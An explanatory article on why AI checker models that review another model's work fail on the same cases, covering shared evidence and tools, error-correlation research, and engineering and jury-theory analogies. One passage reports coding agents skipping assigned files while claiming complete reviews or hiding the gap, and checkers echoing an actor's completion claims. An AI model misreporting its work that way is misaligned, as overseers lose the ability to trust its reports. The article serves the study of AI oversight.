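# Correlated failure between separate AI models that share evidence, tools or context

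## When one AI model checks another

Correlated failure between AI models means that two models go wrong on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. It matters most when one model, the checker, reviews the work or proposed actions of another, the actor, to catch its mistakes. (Research papers also call the checker a verifier, judge, monitor or AI auditor.) Some products use a checker from a different company than the actor because people expect a rival's model to have different weaknesses. If the two models still fail on the same cases, the check costs money and makes people more confident in the work but catches few mistakes.

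The actor is usually a large language model with tools, which are functions it can call to search documents, query a database, run code or change something in another system. Given a task, it retrieves documents, calls tools and reads the results, perhaps many times, and then proposes something such as a report, a code change or a command. A model's context is everything available for it to read when it produces an answer. The actor's trace is the log of its plan, tool calls and tool results. The checker has its own context, which usually contains the proposal and often parts of the trace, and it may have tools for looking things up.

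Some checkers only give advice, while others act as gates that control whether an actor's changes reach a system. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that can commit an action, block it, or defer to a person. Only committed actions reach the target system. The dangerous mistake at such a gate is a false approval, in which the checker accepts incorrect work or an unsafe action.

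Two products use one model to check another's work. Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, has a reviewer called Rubber Duck. The main agent sends its plan, code or tests to a model from another family, which can read the codebase but not edit it. The main agent then decides what to do with the criticism. At first a GPT model reviewed the work of Claude models, and in May GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing. Microsoft's Researcher agent has a similar step called Critique, in which GPT writes a report and Claude reviews it before delivery. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026), Critique is the default when the user leaves model choice on automatic.

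The argument for using a reviewer from a second vendor is that a model reviewing its own work relies on the same training that produced its mistakes. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* says a model from elsewhere is "less likely to share the same blind spots" and gives the user "two independent perspectives". GitHub has some evidence for this from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of hard coding problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that span at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. GitHub gives no figure for Sonnet with a Claude reviewer, so the gain might come from the change of vendor, the strength of the particular reviewer, or just a second look.

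The bugs that Rubber Duck caught are more instructive than the score. In one, new code stopped writing a value to a data store while three other files still read it. In another, a loop silently overwrote its own results, which dropped three of four search categories from every query. Both bugs could be found by reading the code, which both models could do, but the actor missed them. A second model is useful for catching such oversights, but it is much less clear whether it helps when the material both models read is wrong.

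### The backup example

Suppose a company keeps backups of its customer database and uses an agent to free up storage. Under company rules, the agent may delete an old backup only if a newer, complete copy exists. The agent proposes deleting the March backup after seeing an April backup marked "complete" on the storage dashboard.

The proposal goes to a checker from another company. The checker runs its own query rather than relying on the actor's claims. It uses a different interface, a search API, and finds the April backup there too, with the same size and status. It approves the proposal, and the storage system deletes the March backup.

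A clean-up job had already removed the April backup that morning, but the company's backup inventory refreshes only once a night and still listed it. The dashboard and the search API both read from that inventory. The company now has no backup at all, even though two models from different vendors each checked and found one listed.

Both models correctly applied a sensible rule, and neither made a bad inference. The actor's conclusion followed from its record of a newer copy. The checker fetched a second record, which many checkers don't do, and that record agreed with the first. A careful employee looking at the same two screens would probably have approved as well. A more capable model might have checked when the inventory was last refreshed, but only if one of the interfaces showed the date. A third model using a third interface to the same inventory would also have approved.

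A stale entry looks normal, so this kind of fault is harder to notice than an outright breakdown. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents used deliberately faulty tools. The agents reported the fault 91% of the time when a tool returned an open error message, but 59% of the time when it returned a wrong value that looked believable.

An evidence root is the original observation or record from which one or more reports derive, and lineage is the recorded chain from that root to the output a model reads. The reports from the dashboard and the API had the same root. Neither model could detect this because neither interface displayed its report's lineage.

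Zheng and colleagues build the same structure into their test system. The actor reads a view they label A. A second interface, A′, draws on the same upstream data, and a third view, B, is a separately replicated copy with delays of its own. One of their cases concerns a change to a database's structure, from version 4 to version 5, which needs a current approval. Somebody revokes the approval, but A and A′ both keep the old value, so two different models can each read "approved" and let the change through. An automatic guard inside the database does not help, because it tests compatibility and duplicate execution and does not look at approvals at all. Only a fresh reading of B exposes the revocation. (Evidence can also be right at the moment of the check and go out of date before the action runs. That is a separate problem. In the backup example the inventory was already wrong when the first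 model read it.)

### Model-side correlation and operational coupling

Two models can fail together because of how their makers built them or how somebody put them to use. Model-side correlation comes from overlapping training data, a common ancestor or similar training methods. Operational coupling comes from shared documents, tools, data, context or hosting. The backup example is purely operational coupling. One way to tell the two apart is to correct the evidence without changing the models. If the inventory had been up to date, both models would have refused the deletion. An error caused by a misconception both models picked up in training would remain after the evidence was corrected.

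The literature often puts shared models and shared tools under one heading. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) use "substrate" for every technical component whose failures an AI system inherits: the foundation model, the data used to tune its behaviour, the tools and connectors, the guardrails (filters that screen inputs and outputs) and the hosting. Their definition allows for partial sharing. They note that two agents from different vendors that use the same connector framework share the tool layer but not the model.

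Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes a finer division of what changes when a customer buys a second vendor's model. The training procedure and part of the model's ancestry change, but training data typically overlaps across vendors. A customer who swaps one model for another also usually keeps the same agent software, system prompts and retrieval sources. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair, so the same checker can be independent of one actor and correlated with another. Operational coupling also varies by deployment, so the same two models can be independent at one company and tightly coupled at another, depending on what each company has connected them to.

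Operational coupling takes four forms.

The most familiar cause of correlated failure is shared documents. Both models may read the same policy, web page or retrieved passage. If it is false, or an attacker planted it, both start from the same false information. A checker that compares each claim with its citation is useful, but it won't catch an error that the claim repeats from the cited page.

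The backup example involves shared tools and data, where the models call the same function, or different functions that use the same database, cache or sensor. From the outside this can look like two separate checks, since the interfaces may have different names, formats and even owners.

Models can also share intermediate artifacts, meaning anything one model makes and another reads, such as a summary, memory entry, specification, file or verdict. In this case, the checker's evidence comes from the actor itself. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents with separate roles, includes an inspection of 384 cases in which the checker wrongly accepted the work. One recurring pattern was the "echo verdict", in which the checker repeated the actor's claim to have finished without comparing the work with the requirements. Such claims are not reliable enough to accept without checking.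 In a study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. A checker that has only the agent's report cannot see the files the agent skipped.

The last form is shared hosting and test environments. Both models may run in the same cloud region, pass through the same guardrail, or test their work in the same sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). If the test suite in that sandbox passes broken code, both models get the same misleading result.

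When two models share hosting, it is also easy to confuse a joint outage with a shared wrong answer. If the cloud region that serves both models goes down, the actor proposes nothing, the checker approves nothing, and the March backup stays where it is. People notice within minutes. The outage can be expensive, but it does not produce a false approval unless somebody has set up the gate to let actions through when the checker fails to answer. When the models share a wrong answer, both are running and respond on time. Monitoring for outages will not detect the error, and the result on the screen is identical to that of a successful check.

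### The question in engineering

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in machines that carry two or three copies of a critical part. When a single cause disables several copies at once, they call it a common-cause failure. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that such failures have occurred in nearly all complex systems that rely on redundancy, and that the term has no standard definition. Reliability engineers measure the problem with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this measure to AI auditors.

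The corresponding idea in software was N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority answer. Some safety systems used two versions and watched for disagreement. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate processors controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used other procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed. Both designs handle disagreement safely but can't catch an error when the two programs give the same wrong answer, so their safety depends on how rarely that happens.

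In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson measured how often separately written programs fail on the same input. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

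Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

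People make these mistakes separately because the same parts of the problem are hard for everyone. In the terms above, the mistakes are closest to model-side correlation. The programs all read the same radar data, as N-version programming requires. If that data had been wrong, even 27 perfect programs would have failed together, but the data was correct, so the experiment could not measure this kind of failure.

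Knight and Leveson's result came from a single application and from programs of at most about a thousand lines. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Some of its proponents still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same launch-interceptor problem to AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and again found substantial joint failure.

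## Errors that models from different companies have in common

Models from different companies still fail on some of the same cases when they share no documents, tools or hosting. Researchers measure this overlap by giving the models the same test questions, usually without documents or tools, and comparing the wrong answers. If the models share more errors than chance would produce, the cause is how the companies built them or the questions themselves. Experiments on shared evidence need this baseline because two models that both fail after reading a false document might have both failed without it.

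### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: Stanford's HELM, with 71 models, and one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, with 349. Good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average.

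Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the rate expected by chance to 12.7%. The observed rate across the Hugging Face questions was 42.3%.

Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one attracts 80% of the wrong answers while the other two attract 10% each. Two models with nothing in common would then give the same answer 66% of the time when both are wrong, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, which estimates from the other models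 in the study how often wrong answers to the same question coincide. This baseline is better for testing whether two particular models are unusually alike. However, errors caused by a tempting option still matter to anyone who relies on a checker, because a checker that chooses the same wrong answer as the actor will accept it, whatever the reason they agree.

Two models from the same company are only somewhat more likely to share errors than two from different companies. With other characteristics held constant, they agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often on HELM and 6.6 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added about 5.5 points, and more if the other model was also accurate. The strong models that a company would want as actor and checker therefore tend to make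 the most similar mistakes. A model from Google and one from the AI company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also used the answers of strong models to mark other models. Each strong model overrated the models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same wrong answer.

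### Adjusting for chance

Counting only joint errors is one way to keep accuracy from inflating agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the answers and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they look 82% alike before any real similarity comes in. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is:

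CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would give the same answer. For questions with four options and accuracies a and b, it is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3, with the division by three because there are three wrong options. If both models are right 80% of the time, expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they agree on 75% of questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more similar.

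The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so a model that narrowly prefers an answer counts differently from one that is nearly certain. CAPA also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which an older measure called error consistency does not. This matters for checking because anyone comparing two different answers can tell that at least one is wrong.

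Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The researchers also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among more accurate models.

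Goel and colleagues worry about what these results mean for oversight. As models improve, people find it harder to spot the remaining errors and hand more of the checking to other models, while those models become more likely to have the same blind spots. Their evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, so it does not prove that similarity makes a checker lenient. Their tests of similarity also used only multiple-choice questions.

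Different models also make similar errors when they forecast events or estimate quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 (zero means no linear relationship and one means a perfect one), while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Some outcomes may have leaked into the training data, but removing the suspect questions hardly changed the result. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating unknown quantities and found that different models' errors correlated at 0.59. Errors were not detectably more similar between models from the same family than between other models.

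### The picture in 2026

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the ideal test for separating the two kinds of dependence. It gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access or tools. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905.

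Weak models partly explain the vote's poor accuracy, since the weakest scored 0.577 and its vote counted as much as the best model's. But they can't explain most of it, because the average model was right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 15 such models would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

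The models' answers grouped more by ability than by vendor. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same vendor.

Some of these common failures came from missing information rather than mistaken beliefs. Two of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution whose text was not in the prompt, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that, according to Manrique and colleagues, came after the models' training data. Giving the models the missing text would probably have fixed such errors, but every model would then have depended on that text being correct. A remedy for model-side correlation can therefore introduce operational coupling.

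Newer models show the same pattern when they work as checkers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels the correct choice. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two models each err on 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The second model would therefore catch only about 40% of the first one's errors.

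That figure may be somewhat too high. When a benchmark's label is wrong, every model that chose correctly appears to have made the same error, and this matters more for models that rarely err. Hossain and colleagues found that random label mistakes changed little, but they tested weaker models, which were wrong more than a third of the time. Wrong labels affect their comparison between vendors less. Across six frontier models, the error correlation averaged 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

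Models that work in different ways can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two kinds of model that grade work against a rubric, a list of criteria. Three were ordinary language models, which reason and explain their verdicts. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which write no text and only return a probability for each permitted verdict. When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

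The two can be combined by letting the cheap decision model handle cases where its confidence is high and sending the rest to a language model. Even with ideal thresholds, this beat the best single checker by at most 2.7 percentage points. A judgment counts as wrong here if it differs from the human raters' judgment. On most of the panels with graded scales, Jev and all three language models scored work lower than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could produce this difference. Some of the common errors may therefore reflect a stricter standard that the models share.

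### What a second model adds

Asking a second model can still help when the two models' errors are highly correlated, and it is usually better than asking the same model twice. In the estimation study, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models.

Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents, and their results show how much voting can achieve when failures are far from independent. Agents using models from several companies wrote 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle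 that contains them.

Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. About 68% of groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

Much of the drop in the average comes from a single bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average single program failed on about 173. Voting is very good at removing such an outlier because the other two programs outvote it. It can't remove a fault that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. Using different agents helped a little with shared faults. Among pairs in which both programs had some failures, 65% of same-agent pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of different-agent pairs. None of the accepted programs from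 OpenAI's Codex failed at all, so any one of them would have beaten the average vote, but the acceptance test results did not show this in advance.

Voting works best among models of similar quality. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) evaluated every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On the harder of two tests, a majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member, because the two weaker models too often outvoted the strongest. When the models had similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The advantage was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, on a mathematics test where the models' errors were more alike.

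*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a reviewer from another company catches more errors than having the same model review twice. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. GitHub's figures for Rubber Duck lack this comparison. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's ability than from using models from different companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The results should also be treated with some caution because the records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output and Song had to discard one run of doubtful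 origin.

### Choosing a second vendor

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) analyses mathematically which models to choose for questions with two possible answers when the budget covers only a few models. If the models' errors are independent, it is best to choose the most accurate ones. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model may contribute more than a stronger one because it provides information the others don't.

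Under a simplifying assumption that errors do not depend on which answer is correct, they split the information a new model adds into three parts:

added information = information about the right answer − overlap with the existing answers + dependence between the errors

The last term has a plus sign because someone who knows from graded examples how the models' errors are correlated can use that pattern to work out the right answer. A simple majority vote doesn't use this pattern. The selection method of Turkmen and colleagues adds one model at a time, each time choosing the one that contributes the most new information. In their three tests, it beat choosing models by accuracy alone.

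They also show that adding models eventually stops helping. They assume that each answer depends partly on a difficulty common to all models and partly on chance. If every model has error rate e and the underlying correlation is r, even the best way of combining unlimited models leaves an error rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With e at 20% and r at 0.5, the remaining error rate is about 12%.

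Unlike a voter, a checker can object to an answer and leave the decision to a person, so a weaker model might still be useful as a checker if it errs in different places. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones (models anyone can download and run), but the small models were right only 66% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, such a checker would catch roughly 55% of a frontier model's errors instead of 40%. It would also object to about a third of the frontier model's correct work, which is more false alarms than most companies would accept.

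A second vendor is therefore worth trying, but the vendor's name is a weak guide to how many errors its model will catch. To justify the price of a second contract, the model should be about as capable as the actor and catch errors that the actor's own model would miss in a fresh review. Some useful differences don't require another vendor. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends adding human review and rule-based checks. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models wrote formal specifications of what a program should do. Using two different formal languages reduced the rate of identical errors from 10.07% to 5.72% on one benchmark and from 25.23% to 21.88% on another.

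The most direct test is to run the candidate models on a company's own past cases with known answers and count how many of the actor's errors each one accepts. The test should use only cases where the evidence was correct. Otherwise the count will mix errors that the models have in common with errors that bad evidence would have caused in any model.

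## Why agreement does not reveal shared evidence

How often two checkers miss the same fault depends on each one's miss rate and on the correlation between their misses. Let pA and pB be the two miss rates and r the correlation, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the checkers miss exactly the same faults. The standard formula, which Ghanem and Al-Bander apply to AI auditors, is:

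chance that both miss = pA·pB + r·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

The first term is the share of faults both checkers would miss if they were independent, and the second is what the correlation adds. If each checker misses 10% of faults, 1% get past both when r is 0 and 5.5% when r is 0.5. Of the faults the first checker misses, the second also misses 10% when r is 0 and 55% when r is 0.5.

The same value of r can come from similar training or from a shared database, so a company cannot tell from r alone what to fix. The value can also change with the cases. Two checkers that read the same inventory may show a low correlation for months while the inventory is accurate, then miss the same faults when it goes out of date. Even without shared data, an average over all cases can hide how correlated the errors are on bad cases, where an error at a gate is a false approval. *State-dependent error correlations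 shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates correlations separately for good and bad cases. For some pairs of models with highly correlated errors, the errors were more strongly dependent in the bad cases, especially on questions of fact.

### How many independent checkers a panel is worth

Suppose n checkers each miss a share p of faults, and every pair has correlation r. For any given fault, some fraction of the panel will miss it. The variance of that fraction is p(1 − p)/n if the checkers are independent, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of checkers is the size of an independent panel that would have the same variance:

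effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. With r at 0.5, two checkers are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.82. However many checkers the company adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 here.

Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier models as judges and found an average error correlation of 0.56. By this formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a larger panel, measured by Kohli (2026), in which nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

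The effective number describes how much a panel's average varies from case to case. It does not give the chance that every checker misses the same fault, and using it to estimate that chance can be badly misleading.

### When a shared component fails

Reliability engineers describe shared faults with what they call a common-shock model. For a given fault, a component that all the checkers use fails with probability g, and then every one of them misses. If the component works, each checker misses independently with probability q. For k checkers, this gives:

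chance that one checker misses = g + (1 − g)q

chance that all k miss = g + (1 − g)qᵏ

With g = 0.05 and q = 0.1, each checker alone misses 14.5% of faults, and about 5.1% of faults get past all three. If the three were independent and had the same individual miss rate, only 0.3% would. Adding a fourth checker that uses the same component lowers the joint miss rate from 5.1% to 5.0%, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%. But if the company replaces one of the original three with a checker that has the same miss rate and does not use the component, the joint rate falls to about 0.9%.

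In this example, the beta factor is 0.05/0.145, so about a third of each checker's misses have a shared cause. The correlation between any two checkers is 0.31, so the effective number of checkers can rise to 3.2. Someone who treated a very large panel as 3.2 independent checkers would expect it to miss about 0.2% of faults, but it would actually miss 5%.

If checkers share several components, g is the chance that at least one of those components fails. For example, if a data source fails on 3% of faults and a connector fails independently on 2%, g is 4.9%.

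Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the beta factor for Kohli's panel could be as high as 0.46, with an individual miss rate of 10%. The safety standard IEC 61508 expects roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. They call the comparison indicative, because 0.46 is an upper limit and the judges were scoring generated text rather than auditing. The beta-factor model also assumes that checkers with no common components miss faults independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment with programmers showed otherwise, so removing every shared component would still leave the faults that are hard for everyone.

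*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a shared fault that raises the error rate of each of nine workers without necessarily fooling all of them. Suppose the workers normally err 10% of the time, but 90% of the time during a shared fault, which affects 5% of cases. When all nine agree, they are wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent with the same overall rate of 14%, a unanimous verdict would look the same but would be wrong only about one time in 12 million.

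Voting can even increase the errors caused by a shared fault. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three reviewers who approve an action if at least two of them accept it. Without a shared fault, the group approved between 0.2% and 1.3% of unsafe tasks. With a shared fault, it approved 82% to 99.6%, depending on whether the fault was in the original observation, the retrieved documents, a tool, a derived result or a computation. Under the computation fault, two of the reviewers would have wrongly approved 75% and 71% of the tasks on their own, while the vote approved 82%. A majority vote reduces errors when each voter is usually right but adds to them when each is usually wrong. These figures apply only once a shared fault has occurred and don't measure how often that happens.

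### Why comparing checkers in pairs is not enough

Chen shows that measuring the correlation between every pair of models is not enough to determine how often three or more models will all fail together. The table gives two possible results of testing three checkers on 100 faults.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that all three miss | 4 | 0 |
| Faults that exactly two miss | 0 | 12 |
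| Faults that exactly one misses | 18 | 6 |
| Faults that none misses | 78 | 82 |

In both panels, each checker misses 10 faults and each pair shares 4 of those misses, assuming the misses are spread evenly. Every pairwise correlation is 0.33, and the effective number is 1.8. But if a gate blocks an action whenever any checker objects, panel A lets 4 faults through and panel B lets none through. A shared component tends to produce results like panel A's.

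Chen also looked for this effect in 67 real models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the excess is uncertain because the 5.2% is only 17 problems, but the 95% interval for the observed rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, is entirely above the prediction. A simpler prediction matched the observed rate for pairs of models, but the gap between prediction and observation widened as the pool grew.

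On multiple-choice science questions, the models never all failed on the same question. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, they all failed on 10 of 79 questions. A panel's record on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another.

A company could instead count joint failures directly, but this takes a lot of data when they are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a panel jointly misses fewer than one fault in 1,000, the company would need to test it on about 3,000 faults without a single joint miss. Some of those faults would have to be in the shared evidence itself, because a test set with perfect records would never trigger the joint failures that faulty records cause.

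### Checkers in a chain

Some systems send work through several checkers in turn and release it only if all of them accept it. If the checkers' errors are independent and each accepts 30% of wrong answers, two checkers together would accept 9% of wrong answers and ten would accept about 0.0006%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes the case where some wrong answers are more likely than others to pass every checker. In the example below, half of the actor's answers are right, the checkers never reject a right answer, and each checker accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. The figures are the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

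| Checkers in the chain | If errors are independent | If errors have a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

In Han's example, assuming that the checkers err independently understates the failure rate by a factor of 20 with five checkers and about 3,000 with ten, because each checker catches the easy errors, leaving harder ones for the next. The first checker accepts 30% of the wrong answers it sees, the second accepts 51% of those that remain, and the tenth accepts 86%.

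If some errors get past every checker, adding more checkers eventually stops helping. Suppose the same 10% of the actor's errors get past all of them. If half the actor's answers are right at the start, then even with an endless chain of checkers, only 91% of the released answers would be correct. A stale record can cause errors that every checker relying on it misses.

Longer chains can also do harm, because checkers reject right answers too. Han gives an example in which each checker accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are right rises to 78.7% with five checkers, then falls to 62.3% with twenty. This happens because few right answers are clear enough for every checker to accept, while nearly every checker accepts a larger group of wrong answers. After enough rounds, the chain has rejected a larger share of the right answers than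 of the wrong ones.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data. The theory also treats the checkers as interchangeable, which suits repeated calls to one model better than a mixed panel. A company could estimate the correlation by having a checker judge each of the actor's real errors twice. Finding out whether some errors always get through is harder. In the simulation, five verdicts per error were not enough to distinguish errors the checker always accepted from errors it accepted 97% of the time, but fifty were.

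### Jurors who hear the same evidence

Philosophers and political scientists have studied a version of this problem in juries. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the jury grows.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all hear the same testimony. Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The observer would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. If the votes were independent, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires, the first ten would not help predict the eleventh.

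In their model, a juror can go wrong because the evidence is misleading or because the juror misreads it. Voting corrects only for misreading. As the jury grows, its majority verdict approaches that of an ideal reader of the evidence, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

For example, suppose jurors share evidence that points the right way in 90% of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror reaches the right verdict in 74% of cases, and a majority of eleven jurors does in 89%. If the eleven were independent and each right 74% of the time, their majority would be right in 96% of cases. With more jurors, the independent jury's accuracy approaches 100%, but the accuracy of the jury with shared evidence never exceeds 90%.

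This limit applies even to a unanimous vote. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous "guilty" from an enormous jury makes guilt at most 90% likely in this example. A court that required 95% could never convict, and Dietrich and List note that ten million jurors would not change this. Similarly, adding models to the backup check brings the group's answer closer to what an ideal reader would conclude from the inventory, that the April backup exists.

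Dietrich and List assume that jurors misread the evidence independently, but AI models that share misconceptions do not make independent errors. A panel of them may therefore not reach even the accuracy of an ideal reader of the same evidence.

### What two matching reports prove

Dietrich and List's observer knows that the jurors share their evidence, but a program that combines reports from several models often lacks this information. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the reports alone cannot always supply it.

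Suppose a yes-or-no question starts with both answers equally likely, and two reports that are each right 70% of the time both answer yes. If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the chance that yes is correct is 0.70. If the reports are independent, they are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance that yes is correct is then 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

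A rule based only on the reports and their known reliability must give the same answer whether the reports are independent or copied. The correct answer is 0.845 for independent reports and 0.70 for copies. The best compromise is about 0.772, which is off by about 0.072 in either case.

Someone who knows how common copying is can judge matching reports more accurately on average. If half of all such pairs are copies, the right overall confidence in two matching reports is 0.753. But that is still too high for copied pairs and too low for independent ones. A gate that requires 80% confidence would block both kinds, although the independent pairs should pass. Telling them apart requires information from outside the reports, such as a record of where each report came from.

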